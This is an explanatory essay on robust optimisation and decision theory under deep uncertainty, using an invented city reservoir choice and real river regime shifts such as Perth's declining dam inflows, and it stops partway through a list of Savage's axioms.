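# What robust optimisation assumes about likelihoods, and how planners handle regime shifts that have no agreed probabilities

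## States, likelihoods and regime shifts

Robust optimisation is a group of mathematical methods for finding plans that hold up when quantities such as demand, prices or river flow turn out worse than expected. Most formal methods for making decisions under uncertainty start with a list of possible futures and a probability for each. Some kinds of robust optimisation also need probabilities, but the best-known kind needs only a list or range of possibilities. People who plan reservoirs, power grids and sea walls still have to build something when a system's behaviour changes permanently, but both kinds then run into trouble. Past records no longer support the probabilities, and the list sometimes turns out to be too short.

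### A reservoir and three plans

In an invented example, a city draws its water from one river and must choose among three plans. It can keep its current reservoir (Keep), build a big new one now (Large), or build a small one that can be enlarged later (Expandable). The river's average flow may stay as it was (Same), decline somewhat (Drier), or drop into a lasting new pattern (Shifted). The table gives each plan's total cost in each case, in millions, including construction, any later enlargement and losses from water shortages.

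| Plan | Same | Drier | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 10 | 40 | 120 |
| Large | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Expandable | 20 | 45 | 80 |

Each column is a *state of the world*, or state, meaning a full description of how the uncertain facts relevant to the decision could turn out. The three columns together are the *state space*, the set of all states the analysis allows for. A *likelihood* here is the probability of a state, which is the everyday sense of the word and not the statistician's. The table contains no likelihoods, and no plan is cheapest in every column. Keep is cheapest if the river stays the same or gets somewhat drier, but Large is cheapest if the river shifts. To choose between the plans, the city therefore needs either likelihoods or a rule that works without them.

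Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that anyone who starts from such a table has already thought of every action worth considering, found every contingency that matters, and divided the possibilities into states in which each action has a clear outcome. Helgeson illustrates the choice involved in dividing them with a stylised study of the reservoirs that supply Boston. The researchers first set a standard that the system should have a 95 per cent chance of meeting all demand in any given year. They then worked backwards through a model to find the combinations of temperature and rainfall at which the present reservoirs would miss that standard. This divided the possible climates into two states, too dry and wet enough.

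Coarse states like these let climate scientists avoid many questions they cannot answer well. But "too dry" covers everything from a near miss to a severe failure, so no single reliability figure fits it. The invented city has the same problem, because the 40 in the Drier column represents a range of drier rivers. The Boston standard also includes a probability, which accounts for chance variation in the weather from year to year within one climate. An analyst can therefore use probabilities to describe what happens within a state without saying how likely that state is.

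### Four conditions

What the city knows about its three columns could put it in any of four conditions.

It might have *known probabilities*. Suppose the hydrologists agree on 60 per cent for Same, 30 for Drier and 10 for Shifted, and have good grounds for it. Orthodox decision theory fits this condition: multiply each outcome by its probability, add up along the row, and take the plan with the best total. (Strictly, the theory works with utilities, numbers for how much the decision maker values each outcome, and not with money.)

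The city might face *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about which probability distribution is the right one. A distribution assigns a probability to every state. Four climate models give the city four conflicting distributions. Shifted has a 5 per cent chance in one and a 30 per cent chance in another, and nobody can say which model to trust.

Or the city might have *listed states with no agreed probabilities*. Everyone accepts the three columns, but either no one can defend a probability for each, or the parties have different probabilities and no way to settle the disagreement. There is no sharp line between this case and ambiguity. If the city keeps adding distributions to the set it takes seriously until it has excluded none, it is left with only the list of states.

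Finally, there are *states nobody has listed*. For example, a spill from a mine upstream could make the river undrinkable for ten years. That future has no column, so the city has assigned it no costs and no probability. The probabilities of the three listed states already add up to 100 per cent, so the city can give the spill a probability later only by reducing theirs. Theorists call this condition unawareness. It can occur alongside any of the others. Even a city with exact and well-founded odds on three states may be missing a fourth.

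### Knight, Keynes and deep uncertainty

Knight (1921) drew the best-known distinction between uncertainties that can be measured and those that can't. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* sorts probabilities by their source. Anyone can calculate the chance of rolling a six with a perfect die without throwing it. The chance of a house fire can't be calculated this way, so insurers count past fires among broadly similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can neither calculate nor count, because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no adequate group of similar cases, and has only an estimate. Knight used *risk* for the measurable kinds and *uncertainty* for the estimate.

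The distinction mattered in practice because it showed which risks could be pooled. Champagne makers lose a roughly constant share of their bottles to bursting, and they include the loss in the price like any other cost. Risks that a business can group this way stop being a hazard. The city cannot pool its risk because it has only one river and one decision to make about it.

Knight accepted that people form probabilities under uncertainty in this sense, though he is sometimes read as denying it. In his example, a manufacturer estimates the chance of success and also how far to trust that estimate. For a person facing a single case, Knight saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". He also thought that real cases lie along a scale from nearly uniform groups to nearly unique judgments. Both those who want to put a probability on everything and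 those who think such a probability would be made up can find support in his account.

In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) uses "uncertain" in a sense that excludes roulette and applies only moderately to the weather. He counts the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead as uncertain, and writes that about these "we simply do not know". He adds that people act anyway, and behave as if they had properly added up the advantages, each weighted by its probability.

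This drew on Keynes's older view that a probability is a relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, and that this relation need not have a numerical value. Sometimes probabilities cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, there may be no right answer to whether rain is more likely than not. Saying that the number may not exist is a stronger claim than saying that it is unknown. For the reservoir, this means that the probability of Shifted may have no numerical value on today's evidence. If new measurements ever yield a number, it will be the value of a new probability based on the new evidence, not a value the old probability had all along.

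Policy analysts now mostly use another term, *deep uncertainty*, which goes back to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. The study defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the models that describe how the main driving forces relate to each other, the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters, and how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* keeps these parts almost word for word, but replaces the analysts and parties with "experts or stakeholders".

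This definition is much broader than Knight's. The city's decision is deeply uncertain even if the water utility and the farmers upstream each hold a precise probability for Shifted, as long as the two probabilities are far apart and nothing will reconcile them. The definition also covers disputes about the figures in the table. If hydrologists disagree about how the river responds to drought, the 120 under Shifted is in doubt along with the likelihood of that column, and if residents disagree about what a flooded valley is worth, all the figures for Large are in doubt. The drawback of this breadth is that the term "deep uncertainty" does not specify which problem a planner has. A perfect forecast would not settle a dispute about values, so a method that handles missing probabilities well may not help with one at all.

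According to *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025), the most common methods for bringing expert knowledge into policy are still based on prediction. Lempert argues that under deep uncertainty, prediction can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

### What a regime shift does to the record

A *regime shift* is a large, lasting change in how a system behaves, after which its past record is a poor guide. The textbook example is a shallow lake. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how plants on the bottom keep the water clear by taking up nutrients, holding down the sediment and sheltering the tiny animals that graze on algae. Clear water, in turn, lets the plants grow. Nutrients from human activity can build up while the water hardly changes, until they pass a threshold, the lake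 turns murky and the plants largely disappear. Fish then keep it murky by eating the grazers and stirring up the mud. To clear the lake, nutrients have to fall much lower than the level at which it turned murky. *What is a regime shift*, an explainer from the Regime Shifts Database, describes such a shift as a change in which feedbacks are dominant, caused by either one large shock or slow pressure in one direction.

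It is unclear how common this is. Capon (2015) reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems that had terms for sudden or non-linear change in their titles and keywords, and found little evidence of regime shifts even in this favourable sample. Some shallow temperate lakes were a partial exception.

Rivers can shift too, which matters more directly to the invented city. Before the 1970s, an average of 420 billion litres a year flowed into the dams above Perth, in Western Australia. Since 2010 the average has been 76 billion, according to *Wet winter belies true impact of declining streamflow to Perth dams*, by the city's utility, Water Corporation. Rainfall fell by only 15 to 20 per cent over roughly the same period. The rest of the loss comes from the ground, which now stays dry for longer and soaks up rain that once ran off. About 100 millimetres of rain used to produce 10 billion litres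 of inflow, and now nearly 500 are needed. In 2025 Perth had its wettest winter in thirty years, but by September the dams had received only 35 billion litres, a twelfth of the old yearly average.

Perth is one of many such cases. *Comparing drivers of hydrological shifts across regions* (Campion, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model to detect when a river begins to carry less water for the same rainfall. In south-west Australia, 34 of 54 catchments (the areas that drain into a river) had shifted to this state, and only 3 of those had recovered. In the south-east, 129 of 254 had shifted, and 45 of those had recovered. Planners did not foresee these shifts. Many of the models they use to estimate river flow from rainfall extrapolate badly to conditions outside the historical record, and overestimate flow after a shift.

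It is worth seeing exactly where a frequency from the old regime goes wrong. Say the invented city has a hundred years of river records, and in five of those years the flow was low enough to force water restrictions. One in twenty looks like the probability of a bad year. In fact it estimates the probability of a bad year *if the old regime continues*. The figure the city needs is

P(bad year) = P(old regime) × P(bad year, given old regime) + P(new regime) × P(bad year, given new regime)

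and the five bad years bear on just one of these terms. Another century of the same would pin that term down more precisely and leave the chance of a bad year in the new regime as obscure as before.

A century without a shift also does not show that shifts are rare. If the chance of one were 3 per cent every year, a river would still get through a hundred years without a shift about one time in twenty, and the chance of a shift within the next thirty years would be about 60 per cent. A yearly chance of practically zero fits the record better, but the record is consistent with anything between the two. Even this calculation overstates how informative the record is, because it assumes that the yearly chance is constant. In the lake, the danger grows while the water still looks the same. Knight had noted that any confidence in past proportions rests on a judgment, made before the counting, that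 nothing systematic separates the old cases from the new ones, and a regime shift makes that judgment false.

The city might instead use the Australian figure of 34 in 54, but that again raises Knight's question of whether the cases belong in one group. Campion and colleagues found that the catchments that shifted were typically still forested in the west but cleared by farmers in the east. A planner who applied one region's pattern to the other would have worried about the wrong rivers. Some physical knowledge does carry over, such as the fact that dry ground sheds less water anywhere, but it is far from enough to give a probability for the Shifted column.

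Specialists give the city five kinds of advice. The first is to put a probability on Shifted anyway, using the best available judgment. The second is to work with many probability distributions at once. The third is to leave probabilities aside and test each plan across a great many futures. The fourth is to choose a plan designed to be changed as the city learns more about the river. The fifth is to accept that the list of states will always be incomplete, and to prepare for that. Specialists disagree about whether the methods meant to avoid probabilities really do so, or whether they assume them implicitly through the choice of states and standards. They also disagree about whether anyone can foresee a regime shift, or at least give it a probability worth using, and about which method performs best on the same problem.

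## What robust optimisation assumes about likelihoods

Three families of methods share the name "robust optimisation", and they differ in what the planner has to know about likelihoods. Scenario-based methods need a probability for every state. Set-based methods, the best-known kind, need only a set of values to guard against. Distributionally robust methods need a set of probability distributions. The invented city's planner can end up choosing a different reservoir with each family. Robust Decision Making, which tests plans across many simulated futures, is a different method with a similar name.

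### Scenarios with probabilities

*Robust Optimization of Large-Scale Systems* (Mulvey, Vanderbei and Zenios, 1995) starts from a list of scenarios, each with a probability. It proposes this as an alternative to two common practices. One is replacing each uncertain number with a best guess, which can cause large errors, and the other is planning for the worst case, which tends to make plans very cautious and expensive.

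The planner makes some decisions before anyone knows which scenario will occur, such as how many power stations to build, and others afterwards, such as how hard to run them. Sometimes no plan can meet every constraint in every scenario. An ordinary stochastic program, which typically minimises expected cost under known probabilities, then has no solution. Mulvey and colleagues instead let the plan break some constraints and charge it a penalty. With one of the penalties they propose, the planner minimises

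Σ pₛCₛ + λ Σ pₛ(Cₛ − C̄)² + w Σ pₛ‖zₛ‖²

where each sum runs over the scenarios. Here pₛ is the probability of scenario s, Cₛ is the plan's cost in that scenario, and C̄ is its expected cost. The amounts by which the plan misses its constraints make up zₛ, and ‖zₛ‖² is the sum of their squares. The first term is therefore the expected cost, the second penalises costs that vary a lot between scenarios, and the third penalises broken constraints. The planner chooses the weights λ and w. All three terms contain the probabilities.

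One of their examples is to find the cheapest diet with enough calcium when the calcium content of navy beans is uncertain. The calcium content has thirteen possible values, all equally likely. A diet based on the best single estimate misses the calcium target by more than 0.02 units in ten of the thirteen scenarios. With w set to 5, the diet stays within that tolerance in all of them and costs only 4 per cent more.

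For the city, the costs in the table already include losses from shortages, so the third term drops out. With the hydrologists' probabilities of 60 per cent for Same, 30 for Drier and 10 for Shifted, Keep has the lowest expected cost, at 30 million, against 33.5 million for Expandable and 51 million for Large. Adding even a small penalty on variability (λ = 0.01) makes Expandable the best option, with a score of 37.2 against 40.8 for Keep, because Keep is so expensive if the river shifts. But if the probability of Shifted falls to 2 per cent (with 65 for Same and 33 for Drier), Keep is best again, so the result depends on the probability of a regime shift, which is hard to defend.

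Mulvey and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no way to specify the scenarios or determine the right value of w. Their framework lets a planner replace expected cost with the highest cost in any scenario, which removes the probabilities from that term, but both penalties they propose for broken constraints still use the probabilities.

### A set of values to withstand

The set-based family goes back to a short paper by Soyster in 1973. According to Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the idea was then neglected for a long time, until several groups revived and extended it in the late 1990s. In one paper from that revival, *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski deal with hard constraints, which a plan must satisfy for all data within a chosen *uncertainty set*. A bridge, for example, may become severely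 unstable if its designer ignores even small changes in the forces on it. They do not assume the probability distribution of the data to be known "(or even to exist)".

A single constraint is enough to show how this works. Suppose the city can also take water from several tributaries. It installs xⱼ pumps on tributary j, and each pump yields aⱼ units of water. The yield is normally mⱼ but may be up to dⱼ higher or lower. The city needs at least D units in total:

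a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≥ D, for every aⱼ between mⱼ − dⱼ and mⱼ + dⱼ.

This is really an infinite number of constraints, one for each possible combination of yields. To reduce them to one, first write each yield as aⱼ = mⱼ + ζⱼdⱼ, where ζⱼ is a number between −1 and 1. Because each ζⱼ can take any value in its range whatever the others do, the combinations form a box. The constraint holds for every point in the box exactly when it holds for the worst point:

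Σ mⱼxⱼ + (the smallest possible value of Σ ζⱼdⱼxⱼ) ≥ D.

The number of pumps can't be negative, so the sum is smallest when every ζⱼ equals −1. That leaves

Σ mⱼxⱼ − Σ dⱼxⱼ ≥ D.

This is the *robust counterpart* of the original constraint. It contains no uncertain quantities, and a computer can handle it like any other linear constraint. If xⱼ can be negative, the second sum uses the absolute value of xⱼ. The same steps work for sets of other shapes, although the worst point is harder to find.

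Suppose four tributaries have one pump each, and each pump normally yields 10 units but could fall short by 4. The city needs 30 units. It gets 40 in a normal year but only 24 in the robust counterpart, so the plan fails. The box guards against all four tributaries having their worst year at once. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski consider this kind of protection extremely conservative, since the coefficients in a problem will rarely all be at their worst together.

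Bertsimas and Sim proposed a widely used remedy, the *budget of uncertainty*. The planner picks a number Γ (gamma) and guards against every case in which at most Γ of the coefficients take their worst values. The robust counterpart subtracts only the Γ largest of the possible shortfalls dⱼxⱼ:

Σ mⱼxⱼ − (the sum of the Γ largest dⱼxⱼ) ≥ D.

The city ignores uncertainty when Γ = 0 and plans against the full box again when Γ = 4. The plan passes with Γ = 2, where the city can count on 32 units, but fails with Γ = 3, where it can count on 28. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2008) show in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* how to rewrite the problem as an ordinary linear program, even though choosing the largest shortfalls looks like a hard combinatorial problem.

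A budget of two makes sense if the tributaries have bad years for unrelated reasons, such as a landslide on one and a local storm track missing another. It makes much less sense if the whole region's climate dries, because all four then decline together. In south-west Australia, 34 of 54 catchments shifted.

To choose among the three reservoirs, the city compares their worst cases. If the uncertainty set contains all three states, these are 120 million for Keep, 80 for Expandable and 60 for Large, so the city builds Large. If the set contains only Same and Drier, they are 40 for Keep, 45 for Expandable and 50 for Large, so the city keeps what it has. Including Shifted therefore changes the recommendation from Keep to Large, even though the method uses no probabilities.

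### The worst of many distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation falls between the other two families. The planner specifies an *ambiguity set*, a set of probability distributions that might be the right one, and chooses the plan x with the lowest expected cost under the worst of them:

minimise over x the largest value, over all P in the ambiguity set, of E_P[cost of x].

E_P is the expected value when P is the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues credit the idea to Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. They also name maxmin expected utility, the idea's counterpart in economics, as its theoretical basis.

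The city's four climate models give Shifted a probability of between 5 and 30 per cent. We assume for simplicity that Same is always twice as likely as Drier. Every plan's expected cost is highest when Shifted is most likely, so the worst distribution is the one that gives Shifted a 30 per cent probability. Under that distribution, the expected cost is 50 million for Keep, 53 million for Large and 43.8 million for Expandable, so the city builds Expandable.

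| Family | What the city supplies | Plan it chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario-based | One probability for each state: 60, 30 and 10 per cent | Keep, or Expandable with a small penalty on variability |
| Set-based | The three states | Large |
| Distributionally robust | A range for the chance of Shifted: 5 to 30 per cent | Expandable |

The city needed an upper limit on the probability of a shift, but not the probability itself. Expandable is the best option if that limit is between about 17 and 52 per cent. Keep is best if the limit is lower, and Large is best if it is higher.

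In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) point out that the other two approaches are extreme cases of this one. If the ambiguity set contains a single distribution, the problem becomes ordinary stochastic optimisation. If it contains every distribution on the listed states, one of them gives the worst state a probability of 100 per cent, so the problem becomes set-based robust optimisation.

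### How likelihoods come back

In set-based work, the planner has to decide how big the set should be, and usually needs probabilities to do so. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) explains that a box covering the full range of every parameter is the safest choice, but that the parameters are unlikely to all take their worst values together. Researchers therefore developed smaller sets under which a constraint will "almost never" fail, but they need a probability to specify how rarely that is.

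An ellipsoid is the standard example. It is a rounded set that leaves out the corners of the box, where everything goes wrong at once. In the notation of the pumps, an ellipsoid of radius Ω (omega) turns the constraint into

Σ mⱼxⱼ − Ω√(Σ dⱼ²xⱼ²) ≥ D.

A plan that satisfies this will meet the original constraint with probability at least 1 − exp(−Ω²/2), which is 98.9 per cent for Ω = 3. The corresponding guarantee for a budget of uncertainty Γ with L uncertain coefficients is 1 − exp(−Γ²/2L).

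Both guarantees require the deviations ζⱼ to lie between −1 and 1, average zero, and be independent of each other. (Bertsimas and colleagues state the budget version for deviations that are also symmetric around zero.) Within those conditions the distribution can have any shape, which is an advantage over stochastic programming. But the conditions on range, average and independence are assumptions about likelihoods, and a planner who relies on the 98.9 per cent figure is making them.

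The planner can't avoid this by being vague about the distribution. Gorissen and colleagues write that if planners know only the range, the full box is the only set that gives a guarantee. A smaller set requires extra information, such as limits on the mean or variance. Bertsimas and colleagues also describe a guarantee that requires the mean and covariance but not independence. It is weaker, since a radius of three standard deviations guarantees only 90 per cent.

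A larger example shows how much these guarantees depend on independence. Suppose a regional authority has a hundred pumps on a hundred tributaries, each with a normal yield of 10 units and a possible deviation of 4, so the normal total is 1,000 units. With the box, the authority can promise only 600. With the ellipsoid at Ω = 3 or a budget of Γ = 30, it can promise 880 and have at least a 98.9 per cent chance of delivering it. The extra 280 units come from assuming that high yields on some tributaries will offset low yields on others. If the region dries out a little and every pump yields 1.3 units less than normal, each tributary is still well within its range, but the total falls to 870, below the promised 880.

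A regime shift can violate all the conditions at once by lowering the average, affecting many rivers together and pushing yields out of the range. Perth's dams now receive 82 per cent less water than before the 1970s, while the pumps in the example allow for a drop of 40 per cent.

An uncertainty set can give strong protection even if it contains none of the possible outcomes. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski describe an investor choosing among many shares, each of which will end the year either a fixed amount above its expected value or the same amount below. With an ellipsoid of radius 6, the chance that a portfolio does worse than the worst case in the robust calculation is less than one in ten million. Yet if there are more than 36 shares, the ellipsoid contains none of the possible outcomes, because they all lie in the corners that it cuts off. The ellipsoid is a way to set the safety margin,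 and the margin is the right size because of the assumed distribution.

Gorissen and colleagues warn of a related mistake. Some users make the set large enough to contain the true data with, say, 95 per cent probability, and believe that the constraint will then hold 95 per cent of the time. It will hold more often than that, because it also holds for many values outside the set. In their extreme example, the set is a single point with no chance of matching the true data exactly, yet the constraint holds half the time. But the planner can count on this extra protection only if the assumed distribution is about right.

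Set-based robust optimisation can still do without probabilities, as long as the planner accepts the drawbacks of a set chosen without them. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the set's radius a subjective value that reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. They suggest solving the problem for several radii and picking the best compromise between "safety" and "greed". An engineer might also set the limits from physics, since a river's flow can't fall below zero.

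They also compared their approach with the scenario-based one, using 150 shares. Their portfolio never lost money in 3,600 simulated years. A portfolio built with the scenario-based method of Mulvey and colleagues lost money in 7 per cent of simulations with 16 scenarios. With 64 scenarios it stopped losing money, although its returns still varied more. The scenarios and the simulated years came from the same known distribution, so the results are evidence about how many scenarios that method needs, but they don't show how either method performs when the distribution is wrong.

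### When the data fall outside the set

Gorissen and colleagues list three assumptions behind the basic form of set-based robust optimisation, which they take from a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. The planner makes every decision before seeing the data, no constraint may fail for any data inside the set, and the planner is fully responsible for the consequences "when, and only when" the data are inside it.

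The last assumption resembles the weight limit on a bridge. The engineer is responsible for lorries up to the limit, and someone else has to keep heavier ones off. That division of responsibility is sensible if someone can do so. But the city cannot keep the river's flow inside its uncertainty set, and its residents will still need water if the flow falls outside it.

If the city bases its set on the old record, a regime shift can push the river's flow outside it, and the guarantee no longer applies. The plan might still work, but nothing in the calculation made that more likely, because basic set-based methods apply no penalty for what happens outside the set. If two plans do equally well inside the set, the method ranks them equally, even if a shift would leave the city slightly short of water under one and with no water under the other. The scenario-based approach does penalise larger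 failures more heavily, but only in scenarios that someone has listed.

Bertsimas and colleagues tested how well robust solutions perform on data that differ from the data used to find them. They used 300 monthly returns, starting in 1981, for ten share and bond indices. The investor wanted a high expected return and a low probability of losing money. One set of portfolios came from a stochastic program that treated the historical returns as the exact distribution. The others came from robust optimisation with three kinds of uncertainty set: an ellipsoid, a set defined by a budget of uncertainty, and a set based on averages of the worst returns.

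On the original data the stochastic program did best, as expected, but its advantage was at most about 2 or 3 percentage points in the probability of loss. The budget portfolios were generally too cautious. The researchers then multiplied each return by a separate random number between 0.99 and 1.01. The gap narrowed, each method was best in some places and worst in others, and the probability of loss for the stochastic portfolios rose by as much as 5 or 6 points. With changes of up to 2 per cent, at least one robust method always beat the stochastic program. The budget portfolios hardly changed, even in a further test with changes of up to 5 per cent, which badly distorted the results of all the other methods. These figures come from one random trial, though Bertsimas and colleagues call such results typical.

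A plan that is optimal for one exact distribution can be fragile, and robust optimisation can reduce that fragility with only a modest loss of performance. This is useful for handling measurement error, but a regime shift is a different kind of change. The perturbations were at most a few per cent, independent, and as likely to raise a return as to lower it, so they largely cancelled out over 300 months. Perth's loss of inflow was far larger and all in one direction. The fact that a portfolio survives 5 per cent noise is therefore no reason to think that a reservoir plan chosen the same way would survive a loss like Perth's.

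### Decisions that can wait

*Adjustable robust optimisation* drops the assumption that the planner makes every decision now. A factory, for instance, can set next month's production after seeing this month's sales. The planner divides decisions into "here and now" and "wait and see", and for the second kind chooses a rule instead of a number. Searching over all possible rules is usually too hard, so most applications use a straight-line rule,

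y(ζ) = y₀ + Qζ,

in which the later decision y changes in proportion to the observed data ζ. The computer finds the best y₀ and Q together with the decisions for today. A plan with Q = 0 never adjusts, so allowing adjustment can't make the guaranteed result worse. In a small example with whole-number decisions, Gorissen and colleagues get a 7 per cent improvement by splitting the uncertainty set in two and allowing a separate later decision for each half.

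That comparison holds inside the uncertainty set. Zhu and Bertsimas (2025) argue in *Overfitting in Adaptive Robust Optimization* that adjustable plans can do badly outside it, for the same reason that a very flexible statistical model can fit its training data closely and then predict new data poorly. In their example, an operator allocates renewable power in two periods, with a forecast of 2 units in each. Output in either period may differ from the forecast by up to 1 unit, and the two deviations may add up to at most 1. A fixed plan guarantees a total of 2 units. An adjustable plan guarantees 3, by letting one of the allocations in each period equal 1 + u, where u is the deviation from the forecast.

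If output falls more than 1 unit below the forecast, however, the rule gives a negative amount of power. The operator can import electricity to cover a shortage, but can't deliver a negative amount. The fixed plan avoids this problem because its allocations don't depend on u.

Zhu and Bertsimas recommend a smaller uncertainty set with a probability guarantee for constraints where failure is tolerable, and a set that covers everything that can happen for the rest. In their example, the operator requires the allocations to stay non-negative for drops of up to 2 units, which is all the available power. The new rule adjusts both allocations half as strongly, still guarantees 3, and never prescribes a negative amount. Zhu and Bertsimas also advise testing plans on data from outside the set.

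This is good advice for a planner worried about regime shifts, but the example is favourable. Output can't fall below zero, so the operator knows the true limit, and covering it happens to cost nothing. The city also knows that the river's flow can't fall below zero, but planning for an empty river would cost far more than any of its three reservoirs.

### Sets built from data

In practice many planners build their sets from records. Gorissen and colleagues describe one method, which starts from how often each state occurred in N past observations. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution within a chosen distance, or radius, of those frequencies. Planners use statistical theory to find the radius at which the set contains the true distribution with, say, about 95 per cent probability. The radius shrinks as N grows, and Kuhn and colleagues note that with enough data the problem eventually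 becomes the ordinary stochastic program under the true distribution.

The theory assumes that all N observations came from the distribution that will apply in future. After a regime shift this is false, and a longer record makes the set shrink more tightly around the wrong distribution. Some common measures of distance also treat a distribution as infinitely far away if it gives a positive probability to a state that never occurred in the record, so no radius is large enough to include it. A city that used one of these measures with a hundred years of data from the old regime would give Shifted a probability of exactly zero. Other measures, such as the Wasserstein distance, depend on how far one would have to move probability from observed values to new ones, so they allow for values that aren't in the record.

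Budgets of uncertainty are harder to derive from data. Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng (2026) write in *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* that researchers have studied them for well over twenty years without a principled way of building them from observations. Their method makes no assumptions about probability. They treat past observations as a list of points and look for a budgeted set of a similar shape. They scale the list up by a factor α until it covers the set, and scale the set up by a factor β until it covers the list. If a plan is optimal for the set, its worst-case cost over the observed data is at most α × β times the lowest achievable. In one illustration the factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the plan's worst-case cost is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable.

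This removes the assumptions of independence and zero average but keeps the assumption that the past observations are the right thing to guard against. If the river shifts to flows unlike any on record, the factor of 1.56 gives no information about the cost.

### Why planners accept these assumptions

Researchers choose uncertainty sets largely for computational reasons. The robust counterpart of an arbitrary optimisation problem is generally intractable, even when the original problem is convex, so researchers have looked for sets that keep the problem solvable. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give several reasons for preferring ellipsoids, the most important being that the resulting problems have a convenient form. In a portfolio test, Bertsimas and colleagues solved 600 robust problems in under ten minutes, while eight stochastic programs took 5.2 hours.

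A list of states works for choosing among three reservoirs, but it can be awkward in larger problems. Fairbrother and colleagues note that with a list of scenarios, every non-trivial problem of choosing the best combination, such as a route through a network, becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. A budgeted set avoids this whenever the original problem is easy to solve. Planners may therefore choose a budgeted set because it makes the problem quick to solve, and in doing so accept its assumption that only a few things will go wrong at once.

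Limited data are another reason to use robust optimisation. A stochastic program needs a full probability distribution, and its solution can be sensitive to errors in that distribution. A range, or a mean and a variance, is much easier to get from a short record or an expert.

The last reason is to control how cautious the plan is. Gorissen and colleagues recommend that the planner solve the robust problem and then check whether the solution is "too conservative". If it is, the planner can choose a different uncertainty set. This is reasonable when the set is an adjustable safety margin. It is riskier when the set is also the only record of which futures the planner takes seriously, because the state that makes a plan expensive is the obvious one to remove. For the city, that state is Shifted. If the planner keeps it in the set, the city builds Large and spends 40 million more than it needed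 to if the river stays the same. If the planner removes it, the city keeps its old reservoir, and a shift costs the city 60 million more than if it had built Large.

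## The case for giving every uncertainty a probability

Bayesians hold that a probability is a degree of belief, so two people with different information can have different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken. They also hold that no event is too novel to have a probability, because engineers can be more or less sure that a river will shift even if it never has. Keynes thought some probabilities have no numerical value. Bayesians answer that anyone can find the number by asking which bets a person would accept.

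Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe a game that reveals the probability a person assigns to an event. John names a price for a bet that pays $100 if the event happens, and Patrick then decides which of them buys the bet and which sells it. If John thinks the event has a 25 per cent chance, he values the bet at $25. If he names $10, Patrick can make him sell it for less than he thinks it is worth, and if he names $40, Patrick can make him buy it for more. So John names $25. The event can be a single election, or even a horse race that is already over, as long as John doesn't know who won. The game assumes that John has one precise price, that he doesn't mind which side he takes, and that the stakes are small compared with his wealth.

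This gives John a number, but it doesn't show that his numbers must obey the laws of probability, or that a planner needs such numbers at all. Bayesians have three main arguments for these claims.

### Bets that lose for certain

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. Ramsey remarked in 1926 that a cunning bettor could make one against anybody whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, and de Finetti developed the idea in 1937.

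Suppose a consultant sets prices for bets on the invented city's river, each paying 100. A bet on Drier costs 30, a bet on Shifted costs 10, and a bet that pays in either case costs 50. Drier and Shifted can't both happen, so the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities, and the combined bet should cost 40. A bookie sells the consultant the combined bet for 50 and buys the two separate bets for a total of 40. If the river gets drier or shifts, the consultant collects 100 on the combined bet and pays out 100 on one of the separate bets. If it stays the same, no bet pays out, so the consultant loses 10 in all three states.

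The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds a converse theorem, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. If the prices obey the laws of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

One objection is that the consultant can refuse to bet. Another is that breaking the rules could also be profitable, since the consultant would be certain to gain 10 if a bookie took the opposite side of every bet. A third is that bets that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both.

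Ramsey's defenders reply that the loss only illustrates the problem. The consultant values the same protection at 40 in two parts and at 50 in one, which is inconsistent even if no bookmaker exploits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that the argument exposes a real defect of this kind, given idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide choices.

But consistency is a weak requirement. Probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the three states are consistent, and so are 5, 5 and 90. The argument also applies only to people who have set prices, so a planner who has no price for a bet on Shifted has not contradicted anything.

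### Savage's theorem

Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gives an argument that the planner must have probabilities. As Pawitan and Lee explain, Ramsey and de Finetti took the value of money as given and derived probabilities from bets, while von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities. Savage derived both together from a person's preferences among *acts*. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so each row of the reservoir table is an act.

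Savage has seven axioms, and four of them carry most of the meaning:

- The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence makes no difference to the choice between them. This is the *sure-thing principle*. Suppose two dam designs would both cost 60 million if the river shifts, and the city prefers the first. If engineers then find that both would cost 120 million in that state, the city should still prefer the first.
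- The ranking of consequences is the same in every state. A cost of 10 is better than a cost of 40 whether or not the river has shifted.
- The size of the prize doesn't affect which event a person would rather bet on. Someone who would rather bet on Drier than on Shifted for a small prize would do the same for a large one.

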